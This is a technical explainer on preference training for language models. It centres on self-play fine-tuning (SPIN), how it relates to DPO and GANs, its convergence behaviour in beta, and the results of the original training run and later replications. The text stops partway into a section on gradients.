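# Using a language model's own answers as rejected examples in preference training

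## Preference pairs and where the rejected answer comes from

Preference training comes after a language model has learned to predict text. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer labeled better and the other worse, and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Usually a person or a second model has compared the two answers and chosen the better one.

One variant takes less work because it skips the comparison. A person or a stronger model supplies the preferred answer, and the answer from the model being trained is always the rejected one. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of this kind, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which needs no data beyond the example answers the model has already trained on. SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score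 on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, while further ordinary training on the same kind of data stopped producing gains. Later papers disagree about how much of such a gain comes from the rejected answers.

### Policies and supervised fine-tuning

A language model generates an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer $y$ to the prompt $x$:

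$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

A model viewed as a probability distribution over answers is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, its probability is the product of the three, 0.1, and the natural logarithm of that is −2.30. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens and have extremely small probabilities, so training code adds the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. *Q-Reflector* (2026), a paper on a model that checks actions in graphical interfaces, specifies that the sum covers every token of the response, including the one that marks its end, and leaves out the prompt and the padding.

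Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a dataset of prompts with good answers and raises the probability of those answers. Its loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the dataset. The three-token answer above contributes 2.30. The loss reaches its minimum when the policy's distribution matches the distribution of the example answers. There are no rejected answers in SFT. Other answers lose probability only because the total has to stay at one.

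### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, adds a second answer. Each training item holds a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the loser). People also call the rejected answer a negative. The method keeps two copies of the model: the policy $\pi_\theta$, which changes, and a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as SFT left it. Write $\ell_\theta(y)$ and $\ell_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to an answer $y$ to this prompt. The loss is

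$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_w)] - \beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_l) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_l)]\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is held to the reference model. The two terms that $\sigma$ takes in have the same form, and that form has a name, the implicit reward:

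$$\hat r(y) = \beta\,[\ell_\theta(y) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y)]$$

An answer's implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for the answer to the reference model's. It is positive when the policy gives the answer more probability than the reference model does. The loss falls as the chosen answer's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected answer's.

Calling this ratio a reward looks odd, but the algebra supports it. The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, looks for the policy with the highest average reward, minus a penalty of $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference model. For any reward function $r$, the best policy under that penalty has a known form:

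$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is infeasible, but $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt and is therefore the same for both answers in a pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards, so the two $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms cancel. Fitting the policy to the recorded preferences then gives exactly the DPO loss, with no separate reward model to train.

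This derivation assumes that somebody compared the answers, so the Bradley–Terry argument does not apply as it stands when a rule always rejects the policy's answer. Chen and colleagues derive their objective differently, by having the model learn to tell the dataset's answers from its own earlier ones. With the logistic loss, this objective has the same form as DPO's, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$.

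One pair is enough to see the arithmetic. Rafailov and colleagues use $\beta = 0.1$ by default, and the loss needs four log-probabilities (these are invented):

| Answer | Log-probability under policy | Log-probability under reference | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −118 | −120 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −92 | −90 | −2 | −0.2 |

The rewards differ by 0.4, $\sigma(0.4)$ is 0.599, and the loss is $-\log 0.599 = 0.513$. Before the first update the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair starts with a loss of $\log 2 = 0.693$, whatever the answers are. The loss for the pair in the table has therefore fallen, yet the policy still gives the rejected answer about 200 billion times the probability of the chosen one ($e^{26}$). The DPO loss measures change relative to the reference model and has no term for which answer the policy would produce.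 With $\beta = 0.03$, the same four numbers give a loss of 0.635, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model before the loss flattens out.

### Who generates the rejected answer

The formula allows the rejected answer $y_l$ to come from any source. In the original outline, the reference model generates both answers and people label them. In practice, people would rather reuse public datasets, whose answers may come from another model. If that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues advise running SFT on the chosen answers and using the resulting model as the reference, which reduces the mismatch between the reference and the model that wrote the answers.

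Some projects deliberately use another model to write the rejected answers. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), on language tutoring for low-resource languages, takes its chosen answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and its rejected ones from small Llama-3 and Gemma-2 models. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes a recipe that pairs a larger model's answer with a smaller model's and always marks the larger model's as chosen. Rejected answers from another model are easy to collect, but they may have faults that the model being trained doesn't have.

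The alternative is to let the policy generate its own negatives, and then it matters when they were generated. An on-policy negative is sampled from the current policy, while a stale negative is sampled from an earlier version. A single batch of samples can be on-policy at the first update and stale from the second one on. SPIN works in rounds, each of which generates negatives and then trains on them (many papers call a round an "iteration"). Chen and colleagues generated 50,000 answers at the start of a round and then trained on them for two passes. From the second round on, they also kept the previous round's answers, so half of the negatives were already a round old when training began.

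*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of stale answers by varying $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates them. At $s = 1$ every batch is fresh, and at $s = \infty$ all answers come from the starting model. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 53.2% of comparisons after training with $s = \infty$, 81.6% with $s = 10$ and 83.1% with $s = 1$. On the Math500 problems, it got 58.9% correct with $s = 100$ and 53.7% with $s = \infty$. Occasional refreshes therefore gave nearly all of the benefit. In these runs the policy also generated the chosen answers, and a reward model or an answer check labelled them, so each refresh renewed both halves of the pair and the results don't isolate the effect of fresh rejected answers.

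Reinforcement-learning systems that generate answers and train in parallel have the same problem. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) measures lag as the number of updates a sample is behind the trainer, and finds that allowing older samples into training slows early learning. Part of the lag builds up while an answer is being generated, and part while the finished answer waits in a queue.

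Rejected answers can also come from older checkpoints by design. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, adapt a model to one person's writing using fewer than ten examples. Their method, DITTO, pairs the person's text with samples from the latest model in 70% of each batch and with samples from earlier checkpoints in 20%, always treating the person's text as the preferred answer. The remaining 10% pairs two model samples, with the one from the later checkpoint preferred. They argue that comparing only with the latest samples risks overfitting when there are so few demonstrations.

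### Who generates the chosen answer

A human is the obvious source of the chosen answers, and DITTO does use one. Chen and colleagues describe SPIN's chosen answers as human throughout, but their experiments use UltraChat, a collection of dialogues produced with OpenAI's Turbo APIs. Strictly speaking, those answers came from a teacher, a stronger model whose answers are treated as preferred.

The chosen answer can also come from the policy itself. A judge, which is a model or reward model that scores answers, then decides which of the policy's answers is chosen and which is rejected. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling several answers per prompt, scoring them with the model gpt-oss-120b, and pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. For prompts about helpfulness, the developers kept a pair only if the best answer scored above 6 and the scores differed by at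 least 2. They also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than one and a half times as long as the other. If a problem has a known solution, checking answers against it can replace the judge. Lanchantin and colleagues paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one, and skipped any prompt where all the attempts were right or all were wrong.

A policy can also produce a better answer simply because it got a better prompt, and that answer can be a safer target than a human-written one. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two schemes for teaching a model to refuse unsafe requests. The first used human-written refusals as chosen answers and the model's own responses as rejected ones. In the second, an added instruction induced the model to refuse, and that refusal became the chosen answer. The developers adopted the second scheme because the human refusals were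 improbable text for this model, and training it on them made it refuse too often and forget other things it had learned.

The table groups the main methods by where the rejected answer comes from. Fixed-chosen pairing always treats the human's or teacher's answer as chosen and the policy's own answer as rejected, without using a judge to compare them.

| Method | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | What decides |
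|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Human or teacher, from the SFT dataset | Policy at the start of the round, plus older samples in later rounds | Fixed-chosen pairing |
| Teacher-student DPO, basic form | Teacher | Policy, current or stale | Fixed-chosen pairing |
| Judge-ranked self-generated pairs | Policy, best-scoring sample | Policy, worst-scoring sample | Judge or answer check |
| Ordinary offline DPO | Ready-made dataset, often other models | The same dataset | Human or model annotators, before training |

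Real training runs combine these methods. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an openly documented model, combined pairs ranked by a GPT judge with pairs that prefer a larger model's answer to a smaller model's, and found that their gains were complementary.

### Two disputed questions

Evidence is mixed on whether the policy's own negatives produce the gain. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) examined two ingredients separately, sampling from the current policy and pushing down the probability of some answers. Methods with either ingredient generally beat methods with neither, and the benefits add together. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested fixed-chosen pairing with on-policy negatives and found that the negatives added little. On prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, the method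 scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 for plain SFT on the same chosen answers. On a second dataset, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7.

This is hard to reconcile with SPIN's lead over continued SFT, but a difference in set-up may explain the discrepancy. SPIN's starting model had already trained on the chosen answers, so it had little left to learn from more SFT on them. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, made sure their prompts were new to the model.

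Results for judge-ranked pairs are also inconclusive. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, compared one iteration of training on self-generated pairs with one on a ready-made dataset, using the same preference model to label both. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 9.45 points from its own answers and 3.14 from the dataset, while Zephyr-7B gained 5.58 from its own answers and 12.65 from the dataset. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attribute part of the advantage of repeated DPO to the separately trained preference model that ranks the answers. Fixed-chosen pairing doesn't use such a model, so it can't provide that part of the advantage.

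In Pan and colleagues' experiments on UltraFeedback, the quality of the rejected answers affected the AlpacaEval 2 score less than the quality of the chosen ones. When they kept the best answers as chosen and varied the rejected ones from the worst tier to the second best, the score moved only between 36.5 and 33.6. When they kept the worst answers as rejected and lowered the quality of the chosen ones, it fell to as low as 25.8. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports that the quality gap between the two answers strongly predicts the gain, and the Olmo 3 developers made their rejected answers worse to widen that gap.

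### Names that mislead

Method names don't reliably show which model wrote the chosen and rejected answers. "Offline" often means a dataset that other models wrote, but in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments it means the policy's own answers, generated once before training. In the original version of "distilled DPO", as *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) describes it, various models write the answers and the teacher only grades them, though the name suggests that the teacher writes the chosen ones. *G-Zero* (2026) and SPIN both have "self-play" in their titles, but in G-Zero the model in training writes both answers, the chosen one with the help of a hint and the rejected one without.

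The name SPIN is the most likely source of confusion, because the training library verl uses it for a recipe that builds pairs differently. In that recipe, the current model generates several answers to each prompt, a rule ranks them, and the best and worst form the pair. These are judge-ranked self-generated pairs, so the model's own answer can be the chosen one. verl's documentation acknowledges the change, calling the method online DPO and linking it to an idea that Chen and colleagues left for future work, a target that moves as the model improves. A gain from this recipe is therefore not evidence for fixed-chosen pairing, and someone who has example answers but no way to score new ones can't run it unmodified.

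## Running self-play fine-tuning step by step

SPIN in its original form has no ranking step. Chen and colleagues start with a dataset of prompts and good answers, and with a model that has already gone through SFT on that data. They then repeat the same round several times:

1. The current policy writes one answer to each prompt, sampled from its own distribution.
2. That answer becomes the rejected half of a pair, and the dataset's answer to the same prompt becomes the chosen half.
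3. A frozen copy of the current policy serves as the reference model while the policy trains on the pairs.
4. The trained policy replaces the old one. It writes the next round's answers and is also the next reference model.

One of Chen and colleagues' prompts was a question about how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The dataset's answer began with a disclaimer about having no current data, then named buses. The policy's answer gave exact shares (55% by car, 23% by public transport and so on), which the researchers suspect were made up. Training on this pair makes the cautious answer more probable relative to the one with the percentages. In the next round, the policy's answer to the same prompt opened with a disclaimer and contained no percentages.

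### From a two-player game to the loss

Chen and colleagues derive the training loss from a game between two players. One player writes answers, and at the start of a round this is the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The other player is a scoring function $f(x,y)$, which should be high for answers from the dataset and low for answers from $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Fitting the scorer means minimizing

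$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y_w) - f(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$$

where $y_w$ comes from the dataset and $y_l$ from $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The function $\ell$ is the logistic loss, which equals $-\log\sigma(z)$. A simpler choice, $\ell(z) = -z$, also favors a wide gap between the scores, but it has no minimum, so training could push the policy's answers towards a score of minus infinity. The logistic loss flattens out once the gap is wide. It still puts no hard limit on the scores, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, point out.

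Next the writer has to improve against this scorer. The best writer is the distribution with the highest average score, minus a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{old}}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[f(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that equals zero only when they are identical. This is the problem from reinforcement learning with human feedback again, with $f$ as the reward, so the solution has the same form:

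$$\hat\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(f(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

At this point there are still two things to train, a scorer and a writer. Chen and colleagues get rid of one by restricting the scorer to a particular form:

$$f(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is the implicit reward, with $\pi_{\text{old}}$ as the reference model. Substituting it into the solution above makes the exponential cancel $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which leaves $\hat\pi = \pi_\theta$. The policy that best separates the two kinds of answer is therefore also the writer for the next round, so updating the writer only means copying the weights. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that the closed-form solution is usable only if the model can represent it, and that tying the scorer to the model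 also ensures that it can.

Substituting this $f$ into the scorer's objective gives the SPIN loss:

$$L_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

### How it differs from DPO

Within a single round, the loss is the DPO loss, as verl's documentation also notes. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole algorithm as repeated DPO, with the previous policy as both the reference model and the source of the rejected answers.

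In SPIN nobody has compared the answers, but a small calculation shows what takes the place of the comparison. Suppose an observer sees two answers to a prompt, $y$ and $y'$, and knows that one came from the dataset and the other from $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Write $p_{\text{data}}$ for the distribution of the dataset's answers. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $y$ is the dataset's answer is

$$\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y')}{p_{\text{data}}(y)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y') + p_{\text{data}}(y')\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} - \log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y')}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y')}\right)$$

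This is the Bradley–Terry formula with $\log(p_{\text{data}}/\pi_{\text{old}})$ as the reward. The formula therefore holds for SPIN's pairs, but the reward measures how much more likely an answer is under the dataset's distribution than under the old policy. Answer quality affects the reward only through the choice of dataset. Even an excellent answer has a negative reward if it is more likely under the old policy than under the dataset's distribution.

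The other big difference is that ordinary DPO trains once against a fixed reference model, while SPIN replaces the reference model every round. SPIN's penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves in each round but not its total distance from the starting model. Alami and colleagues add a second penalty that pulls the policy towards the starting model. Chen and colleagues also allow SPIN to use any convex, decreasing loss that slopes downward at zero, such as the hinge or exponential loss, but the objective resembles DPO's only with the logistic loss.

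### How it differs from a generative adversarial network

The game resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces samples and a discriminator classifies samples as real or generated. In the original GAN paper, *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), the generator's loss against the best possible discriminator depends on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the generated and real distributions. This is another measure of distance that is zero only when the distributions match.

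Chen and colleagues show that in SPIN, the lowest loss any scorer can reach is $\log 2$ minus a Jensen–Shannon divergence. The divergence is between the distribution of pairs ordered (dataset answer, policy answer) and the distribution of the same pairs reversed. Once the policy matches the dataset, these two distributions are identical and the divergence is zero. The lowest possible loss is then $\log 2$, which is also the loss at the start of every round, so training can't reduce it further.

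In a GAN, the model people want to keep is the generator, and the discriminator is a separate network. In SPIN, the language model they want to keep is part of the discriminator, and the generator is an older copy of it. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) draws the same distinction between GANs and noise-contrastive estimation, a method in which a model learns to tell real data from the output of a fixed noise source. By that standard, SPIN is closer to noise-contrastive estimation, except that the noise source changes each round.

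At the first update of a SPIN run, the rejected answers have no effect on average. The policy and its frozen copy are still identical, and the average gradient of a model's log-probability over its own samples is zero, so only the SFT gradient remains, multiplied by $\beta/2$. The rejected answers start to affect the average update only after the policy has moved away from the copy that generated them. Similarly, Goodfellow (2014) proved in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models* that a version of noise-contrastive estimation with a changing generator is equivalent to maximum likelihood, which for a language model means SFT.

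Li and colleagues classify SPIN as a form of adversarial imitation learning, which researchers have used to train robots from demonstrations. These methods train a reward function to distinguish the expert's behavior from the learner's, then train the learner to maximize that reward. The best-known method, generative adversarial imitation learning, trains two separate networks, whereas SPIN computes its reward from the policy and an earlier copy of it.

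### What one exact round does

Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about the procedure. Both assume that the model is flexible enough to represent the distributions involved.

Theorem 5.2 shows that the process can stop once the policy matches $p_{\text{data}}$, because leaving the policy unchanged is then a global minimum of the loss for any $\beta$. The chosen and rejected answers come from the same distribution, so swapping them does not change the expected loss. The loss is therefore an average of $\ell(z)$ and $\ell(-z)$, which for convex $\ell$ is never below $\ell(0)$, the loss of the unchanged policy.

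If the old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ does not match $p_{\text{data}}$, the theorem guarantees that for some $\beta$ the old policy does not minimize the loss. The proof tracks the loss of a policy equal to $p_{\text{data}}$ as $\beta$ increases from zero. At $\beta = 0$, the derivative of this loss with respect to $\beta$ is $\ell'(0)$ times the sum of the KL divergences between $p_{\text{data}}$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ in both directions. This derivative is negative, so for small enough positive $\beta$, $p_{\text{data}}$ has a lower loss than $\pi_{\text{old}}$.

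Theorem 5.4 gives the exact result of a round with the logistic loss, provided that training reaches the global minimum:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

To see why, take two answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt. They are paired with $y$ chosen at a rate $a = p_{\text{data}}(y)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y')$, and with $y'$ chosen at a rate $b = p_{\text{data}}(y')\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$. Let $z$ be the score of $y$ minus the score of $y'$. These pairs contribute $a\,\ell(z) + b\,\ell(-z)$ to the loss, and this sum is smallest at $z = \log(a/b)$. The best score for an answer is therefore $\log(p_{\text{data}}/\pi_{\text{old}})$, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Setting this equal to $\beta\log(\pi_{\text{new}}/\pi_{\text{old}})$ and solving for $\pi_{\text{new}}$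 gives the theorem.

An invented prompt with only three possible answers shows how much depends on $\beta$:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Dataset | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Dataset ÷ old policy | 0.50 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| New policy, $\beta = 5$ | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| New policy, $\beta = 1$ | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| New policy, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

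At $\beta = 1$ the old policy cancels out of the formula, and the new policy matches the data distribution exactly after one round. At $\beta = 5$ the exponent is one fifth, so the ratio of 2 for answer C shrinks to 1.15 and the policy moves modestly toward the data distribution.

At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, so the ratio of 2 becomes 1,024 and the ratio of 0.5 becomes about 0.001. Answer A, which the dataset gives 30% of the time, gets a probability of about four in a million. Answer C becomes the policy's most likely answer because it has the highest ratio, although B is the most common answer in the dataset. The KL divergence from the dataset to the policy rises from 0.19 to 3.35, so this round moves the policy much further from its target. Chen and colleagues nevertheless used $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's usual default, for most of their run.

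### When repeated rounds converge

Chen and colleagues write that Theorem 5.4 confirms that the process converges to the data distribution. The table shows that this can't hold for every $\beta$. Their paper does not state the exact condition, but it follows from the theorem in a few lines.

For any two answers, define the gap

$$D = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{p_{\text{data}}(y)} - \log\frac{\pi(y')}{p_{\text{data}}(y')}$$

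It is zero for every pair of answers when the policy matches the dataset. Taking logarithms in Theorem 5.4 gives

$$D_{\text{new}} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\beta}\right) D_{\text{old}}$$

Repeated exact rounds therefore shrink the gap to zero only if $|1 - 1/\beta| < 1$, which means $\beta > 1/2$. When $\beta$ is above 1, the policy approaches the dataset from one side. Between 1/2 and 1, it overshoots by less each round. At exactly 1/2, the policy in the example alternates forever between (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and (0.11, 0.60, 0.29). Below 1/2, the swings grow. At $\beta = 0.1$, each round multiplies the gap by −9, and a second exact round would put practically all the probability on answer A.

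This is in tension with Theorem 5.2, whose proof relies on $\beta$ being small enough. A small $\beta$ guarantees that a policy that doesn't match the dataset will change, but not that it will get closer to matching it.

Li and colleagues prove a related result for the KL divergence from the dataset to the policy. If $\beta$ is at least 1, an exact round multiplies this divergence by at most $1 - 1/\beta$. At $\beta = 5$ it falls by at least a fifth per round, and in the three-answer example it falls from 0.19 to 0.12. Their proof doesn't extend to $\beta = 0.1$.

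SPIN can still work at $\beta = 0.1$, probably because real training stops long before it reaches the minimum. If a round moves the policy's log-probabilities only a fraction $s$ of the way from the old policy to the exact solution, the exponent in Theorem 5.4 becomes $s/\beta$ instead of $1/\beta$, as if $\beta$ were larger by a factor of $1/s$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a round that stops a tenth of the way lands on the data distribution, and any round that stops less than a fifth of the way ends with smaller gaps between the policy and the data distribution than it started with.

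This is an idealization, because gradient descent doesn't follow a straight line and a single sampled answer per prompt gives little information about the ratio for other possible answers. Still, it suggests that at $\beta = 0.1$ much of the limit on the policy comes from the learning rate and the number of passes. If so, training too long within a round should in principle do harm, though Chen and colleagues saw no decline when they trained for extra passes in the first round.

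### The original training run

The starting model was zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B. Hugging Face had fine-tuned it on UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 dialogues. Chen and colleagues randomly drew 50,000 prompts from the same set and kept only the first exchange of each conversation. They trained all of the model's weights with the RMSProp optimizer, 64 pairs at a time.

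The settings changed along the way. The paper numbers its rounds from 0, so its "iteration 3" is the fourth round.

| Round | Pairs | Peak learning rate | $\beta$ | Hours generating | Hours training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 1.45 | 4.32 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 1.45 | 8.64 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 1.45 | 8.64 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 | 1.45 | 8.64 |

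The four rounds together take about 36 hours on a machine with eight A100 GPUs. Generating the rejected answers takes less than a sixth of that time. Training time doubles after the first round because the previous round's 50,000 pairs stay in the data.

Those retained pairs also make the run differ from the paper's algorithm, which uses only the latest policy's answers. The reference model is still the newest policy alone, as Alami and colleagues point out, so Theorem 5.4 no longer describes the later rounds exactly. The same derivation gives a formula whose ratio compares the dataset with the mixture of the last two policies. A policy that matches the dataset in two successive rounds would still continue to match it.

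A few details can cause errors when reproducing the run. The documentation for Chen and colleagues' code gives a default of three passes over the data, but the paper reports two. The published running time is consistent with two: at 10 seconds per 64 pairs, two passes over 50,000 pairs take about 4.3 hours. Hugging Face has replaced the starting model since the experiments, so a faithful rerun has to request the older revision. The training data the team first uploaded was wrong, and they replaced it in April 2024.

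### Scores by round

The main measure was the average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard's six benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also used MT-Bench, where a judge model grades open-ended answers out of 10.

| Model | Arc | TruthfulQA | Winogrande | GSM8k | HellaSwag | MMLU | Average | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.41 | 43.73 | 74.19 | 26.76 | 82.85 | 60.92 | 58.14 | 5.94 |
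| Round 1 | 63.40 | 49.18 | 72.69 | 35.10 | 84.38 | 60.03 | 60.80 | 6.46 |
| Round 2 | 65.19 | 55.17 | 72.30 | 35.78 | 84.96 | 59.34 | 62.12 | 6.65 |
| Round 3 | 65.96 | 54.91 | 73.56 | 38.06 | 85.41 | 59.93 | 62.97 | 6.78 |
| Round 4 | 65.87 | 54.90 | 73.72 | 38.97 | 85.54 | 59.99 | 63.16 | not reported |
| DPO on GPT-4-labeled pairs | 63.65 | 55.19 | 72.61 | 33.43 | 84.44 | 58.52 | 61.31 | not reported |

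The average score rose by 5.02 points. More than three quarters of that gain came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. Scores on Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) fell slightly overall.

The gains also shrink, from 2.66 points in the first round to 1.32, 0.85 and finally 0.19. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had reached its limit. They may be right, but they also cut the learning rate to a fifth in round 3 and multiplied $\beta$ by 50 in round 4, and both changes make the policy move less. At $\beta = 5$, a pair's loss drops from 0.693 to 0.007 once the log-probability of the chosen answer has gained one unit on that of the rejected answer, relative to the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same drop takes a gain of 50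 units. With so little left to learn from each pair, the last round would probably have produced a small gain even if the policy were still some way from matching the dataset. The increase in $\beta$ does fit the theory, since only the last round used a value above 1/2, and Chen and colleagues recommend a larger $\beta$ near the end for stability.

Other groups have seen less steady gains when rerunning SPIN. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPIN's average score peaked at iteration 2 and then fell, which is one reason for the later fixes to the method.

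Li and colleagues ran three rounds of SPIN on newer models, again with 50,000 UltraChat examples, and measured Arc, MMLU, HellaSwag and Winogrande. Averaged over these four benchmarks, Qwen3-4B gained 1.5 points, a Mistral-7B model 1.3 and Qwen3-14B 0.4. Plain SFT produced about the same gain for each model. The first two gains are close to the original model's 1.6 points on the same four benchmarks after three rounds, though well below the original 5 points. The results differ mainly in mathematics, where the original model gained 11.3 points on GSM8k in three rounds, compared with 5.8 for Li and colleagues' Mistral model and 1.4 for Qwen3-4B, which already solved 85% of the problems before training.

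### The comparison with DPO and the ceiling

The last row of the table shows a DPO model trained from the same SFT checkpoint on about 62,000 preference pairs, with GPT-4 judging which answer was better. SPIN came within about half a point of the DPO model's average after one round and passed it after two. By the end, SPIN was ahead on every benchmark except TruthfulQA, with its widest lead, 5.5 points, on GSM8k.

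Preference labels still helped after self-play. When Chen and colleagues ran DPO on the round 4 model using those 62,000 pairs, its average score rose from 63.16 to 64.05. TruthfulQA rose by 5.2 points and Winogrande by 4.3, while GSM8k fell by one. Labeled pairs and self-generated negatives seem to improve partly different abilities, so SPIN can be used between SFT and preference training or can replace preference training.

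Chen and colleagues present the result as a model improving without help from people or stronger models beyond its SFT data. OpenAI's models wrote the SFT answers, though, so both methods in the comparison depend on a stronger model, DPO to judge the answers and SPIN to write the chosen ones. The experiment shows that a student model can learn more from a teacher's answers than it does in one round of SFT. These scores don't show whether SPIN does as well with answers written by people.

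The source of the chosen answers also limits the method. The SPIN loss no longer changes the policy once the policy's distribution matches the dataset's, and at that point the policy answers as OpenAI's models did, including their mistakes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target caps performance. Li and colleagues found this kind of limit with their own variant of SPIN, which keeps the same fixed target. The average score on Qwen3-4B improved for the first three of six rounds and then leveled off.

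## What the rejected answer does to the model in one update

As the last section noted, the first update of a SPIN round is, on average, an SFT step. A model with only three possible answers shows why, and what changes afterwards. The policy from the earlier example gives answers A, B and C the probabilities $p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, and we now assume that the dataset's answer is always C.

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each option, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities: $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The gradient of an answer's log-probability with respect to the logits is $e_y - p$, where $e_y$ has a 1 in the position of answer $y$ and zeros elsewhere. If three options have probabilities $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and C is the third, an SFT step on C therefore changes their logits in proportion to $(-0.6, -0.3, +0.9)$.

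### One pair, and the average over pairs

A DPO step follows the direction

$$-\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w\,\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad w = \sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)$$

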